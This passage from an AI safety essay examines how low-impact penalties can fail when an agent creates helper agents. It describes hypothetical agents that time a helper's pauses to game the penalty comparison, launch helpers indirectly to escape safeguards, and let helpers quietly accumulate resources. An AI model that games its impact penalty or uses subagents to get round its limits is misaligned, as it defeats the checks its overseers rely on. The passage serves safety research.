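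The agent can get around this repair too. It programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on schedule, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the comparison with the no-op shows no gain. The repair also removes the protection against ordinary side effects. Breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task incurs no penalty, because it doesn't affect how well the agent can do the task.

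Another option is to measure what the agent and its helpers could achieve together, but the designer needs a rule for recognising a helper. Armstrong imagined an agent that sends a boulder rolling towards the blue button instead of a robot. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had pursued the auxiliary goal. Yet a robot with a fixed program follows a path just as predetermined as the boulder's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a broader version of this problem, in which an agent's own reasoning may create intelligent subsystems that it has to keep weak, contained or aligned with its goals.

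To deal with helpers, Nayebi's more recent design stipulates that the command that launches a new agent copies all five utilities into it, including the one for low impact. An agent could still create a helper in another way, such as by writing a program that somebody else runs. The impact penalty might miss this because it uses the stepwise baseline and measures effects only one step ahead, though the agent is also supposed to wait for a person to approve each action. Checking the helper afterwards has limits too, since Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. A check over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but it would miss a violation that happens later.

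Penalties that do not refer to the agent avoid the problem most directly, provided the baseline is not stepwise. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of air pressures and share prices counts a change the same whether the AI or its helper caused it. In the gym example, an assistant might start a second assistant to cancel the stranger's place. A penalty on the first assistant's ability to make bookings would miss the cancellation. Counterfactual harm would include it if the default were to leave the waitlist alone and the causal model covered the second assistant.

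The drawback is that such a penalty applies to changes in the world and not to the power to make them. A helper could collect resources for years without penalty before it disturbed any of the chosen variables. A designer could instead penalise any increase in how well *anyone* can achieve the auxiliary goals, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at them.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead makes human power the agent's objective. The agent uses a model of the world to estimate how much power people have and tries, within limits, to increase a combined measure of it. A helper that took control away from people would reduce that measure no matter who had built it. The paper claims only that this objective might be beneficial and safer than maximising utility directly. It is not a low-impact objective,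 since an agent that tries to empower people has a reason to change a great deal. A designer who wanted low impact could penalise only reductions in human power below what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start, but the agent's model would then have to distinguish people from the machines acting in their name.
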